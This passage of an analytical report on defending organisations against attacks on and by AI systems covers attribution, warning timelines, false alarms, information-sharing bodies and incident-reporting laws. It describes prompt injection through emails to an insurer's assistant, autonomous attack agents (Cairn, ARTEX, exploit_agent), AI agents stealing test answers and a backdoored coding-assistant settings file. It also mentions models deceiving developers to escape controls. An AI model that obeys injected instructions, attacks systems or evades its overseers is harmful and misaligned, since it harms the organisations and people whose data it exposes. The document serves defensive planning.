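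The discovery on 20 July was still valuable because OpenAI could then stop the tests, which no repair at Hugging Face could have done. OpenAI could also search its own records for stolen data and tell Hugging Face what the agents had been looking for. Rid and Buchanan argue that knowing an attacker's motives makes it easier to limit future break-ins. The motive here also gives other companies that store the answers to AI tests a reason to protect them better, although that reason would be the same if another laboratory's agents had carried out the attack.

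Attribution also affects how long a defender should expect the attacker to keep trying. After the security firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking group in February 2013, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until about 160 days after the report. A company that relaxed after a quiet month would have done so too early. Exposure can also work without a named culprit. Two other spying operations shut down after Kaspersky described them without identifying a suspect or a country.

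Whether a state sponsored an attack may determine who bears the loss, because some cyber insurance policies exclude certain attacks by states. Suppose a company's policy would pay $1.5 million of a $2 million loss, but nothing if a state was responsible. If the company thinks that 20% of the successful attacks it might suffer would come from states, it should expect to bear an average of $800,000 per loss. If it raises that share to 50%, the average becomes $1.25 million. It may then need a different policy or more money in reserve, even though its systems are no weaker. It should also ask how the policy defines a state attack and who has to prove it, since the insurer and the company will have opposite interests in the answer.

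Legal responses depend most on attribution. Rid and Buchanan note that police, diplomats and armed forces all need to identify an offender before they can respond. They also observe that organisations often don't try to identify the attacker when an intrusion has caused no obvious damage, and improve their defences instead. This is a sensible use of limited time for most companies, provided they keep the evidence in case it matters later.

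### Reading "suspected state actor"

Suppose the insurer receives a second alert that attributes the emails with hidden instructions to a "suspected state actor". The insurer should first find out who suspects this and which part of the attribution they mean. A server in a particular country is weak evidence. A provider's account records are stronger, and agreement between organisations with separate evidence is stronger still.

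The insurer can then go through its decisions and see which of them depend on the answer.

| Decision | If criminals sent the emails | If a state sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict what the assistant can read and send | Yes | Yes |
| Check for other ways in | Yes | Yes, more widely and for longer |
| Identify the data most at risk | Whatever they can sell or use for extortion | Perhaps the claims of officials or soldiers |
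| Claim on its own cyber policy | As usual | Check the exclusions before relying on payment |
| Report the attack | To the police and the ISAC | Also to the national cyber security agency |

The restriction on the assistant is the same in both columns, so the insurer should impose it at once. Searching more widely costs money, but if the insurer covers many soldiers, even a moderately likely state attacker may justify the expense, because those customers give a state a reason to come back. If it covers mostly pets, suspecting a state should change its response very little.

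Defence can still work when the attacker is a state. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the alleged state group used a commercial model, and the model's provider was able to detect it. A hidden instruction is also no harder to contain because a government employee wrote it. States may attack organisations that are not important themselves, and the insurer could be a target because it may hold records about important people.

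The insurer should record the suspicion with its source, date and stated confidence, and keep the word "suspected" whenever it passes the alert on. On 16 July, a careful entry about the Hugging Face attack would have read "AI agents, operator unknown". Anyone who had written "probably a foreign intelligence service" would have had to correct it within a week.

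## Whether warnings arrive in time

An alert about hidden instructions in email helps the insurer only if the insurer can restrict its assistant before such an email arrives. For a warning to prevent an attack, its lead time (the time between receiving the warning and the attack arriving) must be longer than the organisation needs to act.

Usually, a researcher demonstrates a weakness and the maker discloses it, ideally with a fix. Attackers then try to exploit it, somebody becomes the first victim, an agency or an ISAC issues an alert, and other organisations protect themselves. An organisation that acts at disclosure has more time than one that waits for the alert, but it also has to deal with many flaws that nobody will ever exploit. Sometimes attackers use a flaw before its maker knows about it.

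The time needed to act runs from the alert's arrival to a working defence. Suppose the insurer takes one day to check whether an alert applies, three days to approve a change and four to test and install it. If the malicious email arrives on the sixth day, the eight-day process is too slow. If managers had approved that kind of change in advance, the insurer would have needed five days and finished in time.

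The same alert can arrive too late for some organisations and early enough for others. The first victim of a new attack method usually has no time to prepare, while an organisation attacked months later may have plenty.

### The Perplexity campaign

The attack on Perplexity in late 2026 produced three warnings, and each reached different people. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity rileva e blocca furto di token con tool AI* dates the attacker's first accounts to 24 October. The attacker sent few requests at first, then about 48,000 in 13 minutes on 2 November. Infobae reports that these requests went to some 28,000 guessed addresses in Perplexity's web interface. According to Help Net Security, two 15-minute bursts of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests followed the next day.

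| Date in 2026 | Event | Who received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | The attacker opens the first accounts | Nobody |
| 2 November | The large sweep begins and Perplexity's monitoring detects it | Perplexity |
| 4 November | Perplexity examines the attacker's server | Companies A and B |
| 6–8 November | The probing of Perplexity stops | Nobody new |
| 2 December | Perplexity publishes its account | Everyone else |

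Perplexity had no outside warning and did not need one, because the checks that stopped the attack were already in place. After detecting the attack, it blocked internet services that the attacker relied on and tightened its network rules. Its own agents also reviewed the attacker's activity at regular intervals for more than five days.

Companies A and B were warned too late to keep the attacker out. At Company B, a program he had installed collected passwords and contacted him about 1,000 times in 15 hours. But he never gained the access he wanted to Amazon's models, and private warning on 4 November gave both companies a chance to remove him while he was still trying.

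The attacker's software, Cairn, made speed more important. The operator gives Cairn a goal, and it records what its AI agents discover as "facts" in a graph and gives them new tasks, called "intents". Each agent has a command line, network access and a web browser. Help Net Security reports that the agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but later tasks used 19 of them as starting points. A company that blocks such an agent should therefore expect it to try the same weakness again by another route.

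The public account came 28 days after the private notices and more than three weeks after the probing of Perplexity stopped. Any other company the same operator attacked in November learned of the campaign too late to prevent the attack. The account could still help companies that face a similar attack later. Perplexity had a good reason not to publish on 4 November, because publishing would have revealed to the attacker that it had found his server.

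### ARTEX and the FBI alert

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 and later said it was for authorised security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI issued its alert on 13 November and that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. The alert came 10 to 15 weeks after the first known criminal use, depending on when in August that use began.

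Many organisations had become victims by then. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists attacks on three South Korean banks that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which involved ARTEX. In the ConnectWise case, the security firm Huntress found at least 162 compromised customer environments, or about 7% of the 2,250 the attackers had tried to enter.

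Attentive readers could have learned about ARTEX before the FBI alert. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, five weeks earlier, after reports of abuse. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, published an advisory on AI agents on 15 October. Amazon's decoys had been recording ARTEX agents since 3 October, IBTimes UK reports, but Amazon did not publish the results until the day of the FBI alert. News of the withdrawal was less useful than the alert because it showed only that criminals were using the tool, while the alert also included indicators and advice on defence.

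Some of that advice takes much longer to follow than an attack takes to carry out. The FBI's recommendations included listing all internet-facing applications, restricting access to cloud administration pages and searching for exposed secrets, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). A large company may need weeks to list all its applications. Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours, so a company that started the list when the attack began would not finish in time.

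The alert was still worth issuing because further attacks were likely, and organisations that had not yet been attacked had some time to prepare. Copies of ARTEX and a paid version remained in circulation, and researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed online in early November, though nobody knows how many of those belonged to criminals.

### Two flaws in Langflow

Langflow is an open-source visual tool for building AI applications by connecting models, data and other components. A Langflow server often holds keys for all of them. Two of its flaws let attackers run code on the server without logging in, and their dates show that whether a company acts in time can depend on which warning it waits for.

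| Event | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of the details | 9 April 2025 | 17 March 2026 |
| First reported attempts to exploit it | By 12 April 2025 | 18 March 2026 |
| CISA adds it to its catalogue | 5 May 2025 | 25 March 2026 |

Langflow released a version that fixed the 2025 flaw about a week before the security firm Horizon3.ai published the details. Companies that installed new versions promptly were protected against it before the attacks began. Those that waited for Horizon3.ai's article had about three days to update before the attacks, and those that waited for CISA's warning were more than three weeks late.

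Defenders had less time to respond to the 2026 flaw. Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit it about 20 hours after the disclosure, before anyone had published working attack code, so the attackers had probably built their own from the description. CISA listed the flaw a week later.

These dates mark the earliest reported attempts. A particular company may have had longer, because attackers do not reach every server on the first day. Few flaws in AI software attract attackers. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google tracked 2,076 such flaws between January 2025 and August 2026 and could confirm exploitation of only a handful, including the 2025 Langflow flaw.

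### From a patch to an attack

A patch, the update that fixes a flaw, also shows attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. This comparison used to take a skilled person a long time, but attackers now give much of the work to AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, finding a flaw this way is easier than discovering an unknown one because the model has far less code to read.

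On 16 November 2026 Google reported a system that carries out attacks from start to finish without a person. Its researchers found a server open to the internet running software called exploit_agent. The program compares popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch repaired, writes an attack and launches it at sites that have not updated. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google had written in its September report that it "has not yet observed" fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026), a statement that was out of date within about ten weeks.

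ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) says that attackers now write and launch exploits within hours of a patch. The cases with published dates were slower. In late August, two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, became public. Researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day, but the large campaign began on the fourth day, when an attacker who probably used AI struck hundreds of organisations. Attackers also took up to four days to exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and five more groups were exploiting it by the end of the first week. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) notes that Google did not say how many sites exploit_agent had attacked. The server is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how often companies will have only hours to respond.

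A company that installs urgent patches within three days would have been protected before the main PaperCut campaign, but not before the first attempts on Langflow in 2026. In May 2026 CERT-In asked organisations to fix actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible". A 12-hour deadline would have been fast enough in both cases if the company had started at disclosure instead of waiting for proof of exploitation.

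Even a short patching deadline can be too late, because attackers may be able to act before the patch comes out. Before the official fix for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, somebody had published a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. A single very early attack can lower this mean a lot. If attackers exploit three flaws five days after the patch and a fourth 43 days before it, the mean is also minus seven, although a quick update would have helped with three of the four. The estimate also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority.

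When no patch exists, a company has to protect itself another way, such as taking the system off the internet. The owners of refrigeration controllers in some French supermarkets had no patch to install during attacks in October 2026. Danfoss, the manufacturer, said most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received updates.

Google's November report also covers attacks that patching does not address. Its incident-response unit, Mandiant, handled several cases of LLMjacking in 2026 in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million. At $100,000 a day, an automatic limit that cuts off the account after an hour would hold the loss to about $4,200. The owner would not need a prior warning about the thief, because the unusual spending would reveal the theft.

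A late report can also help a firm find an intruder who is already inside. A suspected North Korean group broke into cryptocurrency firms and edited a settings file for the programming assistant Claude Code. When a programmer opened the assistant, it downloaded a backdoor. A firm that reads about this attack can check its own copies of the file the same day, even if the intruder broke in three months earlier.

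### Google's forecast

OKdiario reports that Google also expects AI agents to attack with almost no human help within one to three months, and fully autonomously within three to six. Counted from 16 November, the later period runs from mid-February to mid-May 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* calls the expected attacks "sophisticated". That may be how they would differ from exploit_agent, which already finds and exploits flaws alone.

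The forecast may prove wrong, and Google has a commercial interest in it, since *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* presents the company's security products as the answer to the danger. Google's September report suggested that attackers were moving towards autonomous use, and the company found an example soon afterwards. This is some evidence for the forecast, although both the prediction and the example came from Google.

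The forecast does not specify a target or flaw, so the insurer cannot respond as it would to an alert about its email assistant. But the insurer can use the forecast to decide on work that takes months, such as completing its inventory or learning to install patches in one day instead of eight. Those improvements would be worthwhile even if the fully autonomous attacks arrived a year later than forecast.

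### The cost of false alarms

Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, and most early warnings will not be followed by an attack on the organisation that receives them. Suppose the insurer receives 500 alerts a year, 10 of which matter to it, and builds a filter that keeps 90% of those 10 and 5% of the rest. Staff would then see about 34 alerts a year, 9 that matter and about 25 that do not, and would miss one that matters.

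If checking an alert takes six hours, the filter cuts the staff's work from 3,000 hours a year to about 200, because they check 34 alerts instead of 500. Nearly three out of four of those 34 are still false alarms, even though the filter passes only one unimportant alert in 20. Unimportant alerts are so common that even this small share of them outnumbers the important ones.

A looser filter might keep all 10 important alerts and 20% of the others. Staff would see 108 alerts, about 74 more than with the stricter filter, and would catch one important alert that the stricter filter missed. At $600 per check, the extra work would cost roughly $45,000 a year. If the missed alert had a 5% chance of leading to a $2 million loss, catching it would be worth up to $100,000, and the insurer should choose the looser filter. If the chance were 1%, catching it would be worth at most $20,000, and the stricter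 filter would be better.

The problem is worse for anyone who starts from every published flaw. Google observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, or about 23 in every 10,000. The insurer's stricter filter would pass about 21 of those 23 and about 499 others, so only 4% of the flaws that reached the staff would be exploited ones. The insurer should therefore first discard the flaws in products it does not have, which takes little work once it has an inventory.

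AI also adds false alarms. Hindustan Times reported that after the PHP fix in October, people posted hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work, most of them probably written with AI. Security teams had to test them while watching for a real one, which took time from the same people who would have had to respond to an attack.

### Why people miss warnings

Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) studied the problem in *Pearl Harbor*, her history of the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. She distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had many signals, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages, but they also had a great deal of information that pointed to attacks elsewhere or to no attack. The important signals were easy to pick out only after the attack, when everyone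 knew what they meant.

Her account also includes warnings that reached the right place in time. Radar operators in Hawaii detected the approaching aircraft about 50 minutes before the attack, but the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers he was expecting. Ten days earlier, Washington had warned the army's commander there that war might be close, but did not tell him what kind of attack to prepare for. He prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb.

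The insurer could make the same mistake as the commander. If its managers receive an alert with no more detail than "attackers are targeting AI systems", one may replace the model keys and another may block a chatbot, while the email assistant keeps reading messages from strangers.

Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, blames the people who receive warnings more than those who collect the information. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and leaders tend to interpret it according to what they already expect. They also know the drawbacks of responding, while the attack is only a possibility. Betts doubts that better procedures can remove the problem. If analysts warn more readily, they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore the warnings.

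Israel's experience in 1973 illustrates the danger. In the spring, Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and Israel called up some of its forces at considerable expense, but no attack came. Similar preparations in the autumn caused less alarm, and Egypt and Syria attacked in October.

A warning that prevents an attack may also look like a false alarm afterwards. Google describes an attacker who planned to use an exploit on a wide scale, and says that its own discovery of the exploit "may have prevented that from happening". If so, the potential victims saw no attack, and a manager who judged warnings only by whether attacks followed would count this one as a mistake. Google cannot be sure that its discovery prevented the attack, because the attacker might have given up for another reason. An organisation should therefore be careful about judging its sources only by how often their predictions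 come true.

Betts's argument is a good reason not to expect perfect warnings, but many of the insurer's responses, unlike a government's decision to mobilise an army, are cheap and easy to reverse. If disconnecting the email assistant costs $2,000 a day and a successful attack would cost $2 million, disconnecting it for a day is worthwhile whenever the chance of a successful attack that day is above one in 1,000. The insurer can therefore afford many false alarms, provided its staff know they are allowed to act on a warning.

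### Actions agreed beforehand

An organisation can respond faster by deciding in advance what it will do if a particular event, or trigger, occurs. It can then make the decision without time pressure, and the person on duty only has to judge whether the trigger has occurred. The organisation might agree on these triggers with its insurer.

| Trigger | Agreed action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tries the fake key planted in the assistant's mailbox | Disconnect the assistant | 15 minutes |
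| Spending on a model account reaches three times its usual level | Suspend the key | Immediate and automatic |
| A maker discloses a serious flaw in an internet-facing AI server | Install the patch or take the server offline | 12 hours |
| Another insurer reports a successful attack on a similar assistant | Have an employee approve outgoing messages | One day |

Each trigger needs a named person who can order the action, including at night and at weekends. The insurer should also rehearse the actions, because a rule to take a server offline within 12 hours is of little use if nobody knows which other systems depend on it.

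The triggers in the table have very different false-alarm rates. An attempt to use the fake key is almost never a false alarm, but spending can triple because a department has started a new project, and an automatic suspension would then interrupt honest work. The insurer could shorten the interruption by letting the department restore its key after a phone call.

### Private notice

A private notice has two advantages over a public alert. It can go out before the investigation ends, because the sender can warn the recipient without alerting the attacker. It also concerns the recipient's own systems, so the recipient can skip most of the work of deciding whether it applies.

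Private notice reaches only the victims the sender can identify, which in Perplexity's case meant two companies. The recipient must also have someone who will read the message and believe it. A stranger's email saying that an AI agent has taken over a demonstration system may look like fraud. The insurer can prepare by publishing a security contact and deciding how staff will verify a notice, for example by calling the sender's company on a number they looked up themselves.

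### Scanning as an early sign

Attackers often look for targets before they attack, so an increase in scanning can serve as a warning even when there has been no earlier victim. The best evidence concerns ordinary network equipment. In *Early Warning Signals* (2025), the security firm GreyNoise examined 216 sudden increases in scanning and other hostile activity aimed at the products of eight companies, including Cisco and Fortinet. A new flaw in the same company's technology became public within six weeks in 80% of the cases, and within three weeks in half of them.

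The result is less impressive if new flaws in these products appear often anyway. If one of the companies disclosed a flaw in 70% of all six-week periods, an increase in scanning would raise the chance of a disclosure only from 70% to 80%. The same increase would be a much stronger sign for a product with one new flaw a year. GreyNoise sells information about scanning, and its study did not cover AI systems, so the insurer should not assume that the same percentages apply to model servers.

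Recent attacks offer some evidence closer to AI. Perplexity's attacker opened accounts and probed quietly for nine days before the large sweep. Those requests could have served as a warning, but Perplexity detected the campaign only on 2 November, when the volume rose. Each account had shown only a small part of the activity. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents 41 days before the FBI alert. If Amazon had published sooner, it could have given others a useful early warning.

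According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026), an attacker used a modified version of the AI tool PentAGI to scan many organisations in Asia from late August to early October. Google reported the scans in mid-November, so those organisations could have used them as a warning only if they had noticed them in their own records.

Google expects AI tools to become quieter. They now send so much traffic that a defender has a fair chance of noticing them, although an attack that takes three hours leaves little time to respond. Scanning would also give no warning of a single, carefully written email to the insurer's assistant, because the sender may never have probed the insurer's servers.

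Every server on the internet receives some scanning, so the insurer should compare current scanning with its normal level and start with simple measures. If requests to its model server suddenly rise tenfold, it can check that the server requires a login, install any waiting patches and watch the logs more closely for a few weeks. Taking the server offline would make sense only if there were another warning sign, such as a newly disclosed flaw in the server's software.

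## Who should collect and share the reports

### Why firms hold back

The victim of an attack often knows something that could protect other organisations, but it bears the cost of sharing that information and gets little of the benefit. Suppose one of the 60 insurers in the ISAC is deciding whether to report an attack on its email assistant. Preparing the report would take $10,000 of staff time. Its lawyers see a 1% chance that the report will lead to a $2 million lawsuit, which adds an expected cost of $20,000. If the warning would save each of the other 59 insurers $3,000 on average, they would save $177,000 in total, while the reporting insurer would lose an expected $30,000.

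Removing the risk of a lawsuit would cut that loss to $10,000. The insurer would gain from sharing only if each report it sent brought back at least four equally useful ones. An ISAC therefore works best when members expect each other to contribute reports, not just read them.

Firms have other reasons to keep quiet. Customers may leave an insurer that admits its assistant leaked their medical claims, and rivals may learn which models and suppliers it uses. Antitrust law also limits what competing companies can agree to do together. If several AI developers jointly closed a reseller's accounts, for example, the reseller might accuse them of an illegal boycott.

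Preparing a report is also slow. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners, of whom 13 had difficulty separating an attacker's traces from ordinary activity, 10 had difficulty matching behaviour to standard techniques, and seven had difficulty with the formats that sharing systems require. Only three used language models for the work. In the researchers' tests, models told to put privacy first found nearly every detail that identified the victim. But they could not determine which details a recipient would need, so an analyst would still have to decide whether to name the insurer's assistant.

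### What US law protects

The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers call it CISA 2015, but "the 2015 Act" avoids confusion with the agency, CISA. The Act lets companies share signs of an attack and ways of defending against it, but does not require them to.

Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the Act's main protections for companies that share information. They are exempt from antitrust law when they share, keep attorney-client privilege, and can give the government commercial information in confidence. The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) adds that the Act limits how regulators may use the information they receive. These protections cover sharing information about an attack, not the attack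 itself, so a customer could still sue the insurer for leaking a medical claim.

The Act predates commercial language models. It clearly covers attacks that use a stolen key, but it may not cover distillation attacks, because it excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. An AI developer would therefore need legal advice before warning competitors about suspicious paying customers.

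The protections are also temporary. The Act expired on 30 September 2025 and was not in force during the government shutdown that followed. It lapsed again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since extended it until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations support the extension, but that a vote to begin debating the Senate's own defence bill failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has held up separate attempts to renew it because he wants changes to protect free speech.

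It isn't clear how much a lapse matters. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the lapse in autumn 2025 seemed to have little effect on sharing. Companies may rely on the Act less than their associations claim, or they may have expected Congress to restore it. Congress did make the February 2026 extension retroactive. A lapse that companies didn't expect Congress to reverse would be a better test.

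### How much security firms share

Vasan and colleagues cite a finding that 67% of security vendors analyse threats but only 17% share intelligence. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, after sending 30 vendors harmless programs that looked suspicious. When a vendor ran one, the program contacted a web address unique to that run and left behind a modified copy of itself, which would contact a new address if somebody ran it. The researchers could therefore follow both the programs and the addresses from one company to another.

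About 20 of the 30 security vendors ran the programs, which were ordinary malware, to see what they did. About five shared what they learned, and two contributed to getting a web address shut down. These figures do not measure how many victims report attacks or how anyone shares information about attacks on AI. The method might also miss a vendor that warned its own customers without anyone contacting the address.

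Galloway and colleagues found that information that did spread almost always led somebody to disrupt the threat. Four vendors did much of the redistribution, while most others used information without passing it on. When sharing was delayed by hours to days, others took up to 20% longer to block or suspend an address. Vendors also passed on web addresses far more often than the programs themselves. If they treat AI the same way, customers may receive the address that a poisoned model contacts but no copy of the model to study.

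### Voluntary channels for attacks on AI

MITRE (2024) launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 with more than 15 companies. Anyone can submit a report of an attack or accident involving an AI system in use. MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership, and members receive anonymised reports from others. Making access depend on contributing is a sensible way to deal with members who read reports but don't submit any.

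The scheme's records are based on STIX 2.1, a standard format for threat information (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024). A STIX file describes each element of an incident as a separate object and states how the objects are connected. The insurer's report might contain one object for the technique of indirect prompt injection, another for the email assistant, and a link showing that the attacker used the technique against the assistant. A recipient's software can then search thousands of reports for the same technique. MITRE's records cover the AI components and users affected, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident.

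A case that the project added to ATLAS shows why incident reports are useful even when a flaw is already known. Part of Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many computers, accepted jobs from anyone. People disagreed about whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans did not look for it. Attackers used it for seven months to steal information and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate that the hijacked machines and computing time were worth almost $1 billion. A company that relied on scans would have missed the problem, but it could have learned what to check from a victim's report.

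CISA published its own guide, the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's programme for working with companies and other governments. The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024 and contains two checklists. One helps a company volunteer information, such as suspicious activity or a new trend, before it has an incident of its own. The other covers a particular incident or vulnerability, including the affected AI system, how the company found the problem and what traces the attacker left. The sender can also mark how widely CISA may share the information. CISA can then combine it with other reports and warn organisations that may be at risk.

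AI developers have a more exclusive channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. A prompt that gets past one company's safety rules often works on another's model, so a developer that discovers one can usefully warn its competitors. The insurer is not a member and would benefit only indirectly, when a developer improved the model behind the insurer's assistant. The Forum also concentrates on severe dangers to the public, so its members may have little reason to discuss a stolen key.

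### The dispute over an AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, in collaboration with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

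In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that officials were still considering several options for an AI information-sharing center and had no timetable. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him describing the proposal as "a pre-decisional memo". He wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. There was no sign of a launch by late November 2026, 16 months after the plan for the center.

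The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, thinks a new centre is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that the government can already send intelligence about AI to existing centres. The IT-ISAC has forums on AI, and centres in different industries exchange information through a national council. Each centre also knows its own members, so a centre for insurers, for example, would understand what an email assistant does with a medical claim better than a general AI centre would.

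The IT-ISAC argues against a new centre partly on the grounds that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and it notes that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. That is a good reason not to create an ISAC for attacks carried out with AI, but it does not apply to attacks on AI systems, where the victims share a technology. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members and government attention.

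Banerjee and Aarne recommend an AI-ISAC in which national security agencies and frontier developers (the companies that build the most advanced models) would warn each other. The case for including these developers is strongest for attacks that their customers can't see. If a spy placed poisoned documents online, several developers might collect them for training, while an intelligence agency might know who had put them there. The insurer's ISAC would have neither piece of information. Developers can also see whether the same account is attacking many customers, which no single customer can do.

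People are therefore using one name for two rather different centres. The Action Plan's centre would serve many industries and overlap with existing ISACs. Banerjee and Aarne's would connect a few developers with the government, and the ISACs that the IT-ISAC defends already do much less of that work. If officials create only one, Banerjee and Aarne's would fill a larger gap, provided it sends usable warnings to the existing centres. Without those warnings, the insurer would be no better informed.

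### Gold Eagle and CISA's smaller role

The administration moved faster on a related problem. AI models now find so many software flaws that makers struggle to check them all. By July 2026 the government had a new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to deal with these flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it under Executive Order 14409.

AI developers and infrastructure companies can send Gold Eagle the software flaws their models find. Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real and removes duplicates, then notifies the software's maker through VINCE, a disclosure system at Carnegie Mellon University. It also helps prioritize repairs and distribute patches. Participants can coordinate their searches so they do not all examine the same program.

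Gold Eagle handles software flaws found by AI models, though it is easy to mistake for a centre that collects attacks on AI. It could handle a flaw in Langflow, which is software, if an AI model had found it, but not the email that misled the insurer's assistant. Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act. According to Federal News Network, industry associations told House leaders in July that the programme was "fundamentally at risk" unless the Act was extended.

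CISA helps run Gold Eagle but has lost influence elsewhere. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure companies, AI firms and civil society. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

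*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation for the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. AI companies could then receive free security services and threat intelligence. CISA already manages eight other sectors, which is a good argument for the proposal. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects departments to fight over the role if the government tries to choose a lead agency.

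In practice, a victim may not know whom to call. CISA's playbook is little help if the people who should act on reports work for another body, or if CISA has too few staff left to read them. Andersen said in February that CISA was trying to replace the staff it had lost.

### Legal duties to report

Several laws now require some companies to report, but most cover harm caused by AI rather than attacks on it. The table compares these laws with a general American rule on cyber incidents, which will implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022.

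| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Does an attack without serious harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually not |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Sometimes |
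| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Usually not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | Probably not |
| US rule under CIRCIA | Most larger companies in 16 sectors | CISA | Within 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | Yes, if the effect on data or systems is substantial |

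In the EU, a serious incident involving a high-risk system means death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, but the reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

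Under California's law, which has applied since January 2026, unauthorised access to a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophe, which it defines as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is hurt, an incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

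New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text follows California's closely, so the main difference for developers is the shorter deadline.

If a thief copied a developer's model weights but had not yet used them, a developer following the EU code would have to report the theft within five days, but in California it would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. That delay would be bad for other developers, who would most want to hear about the theft while the thief was still trying the same method. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion either, so California's injury tests would not have required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI's lawyers would still have had to decide whether the agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

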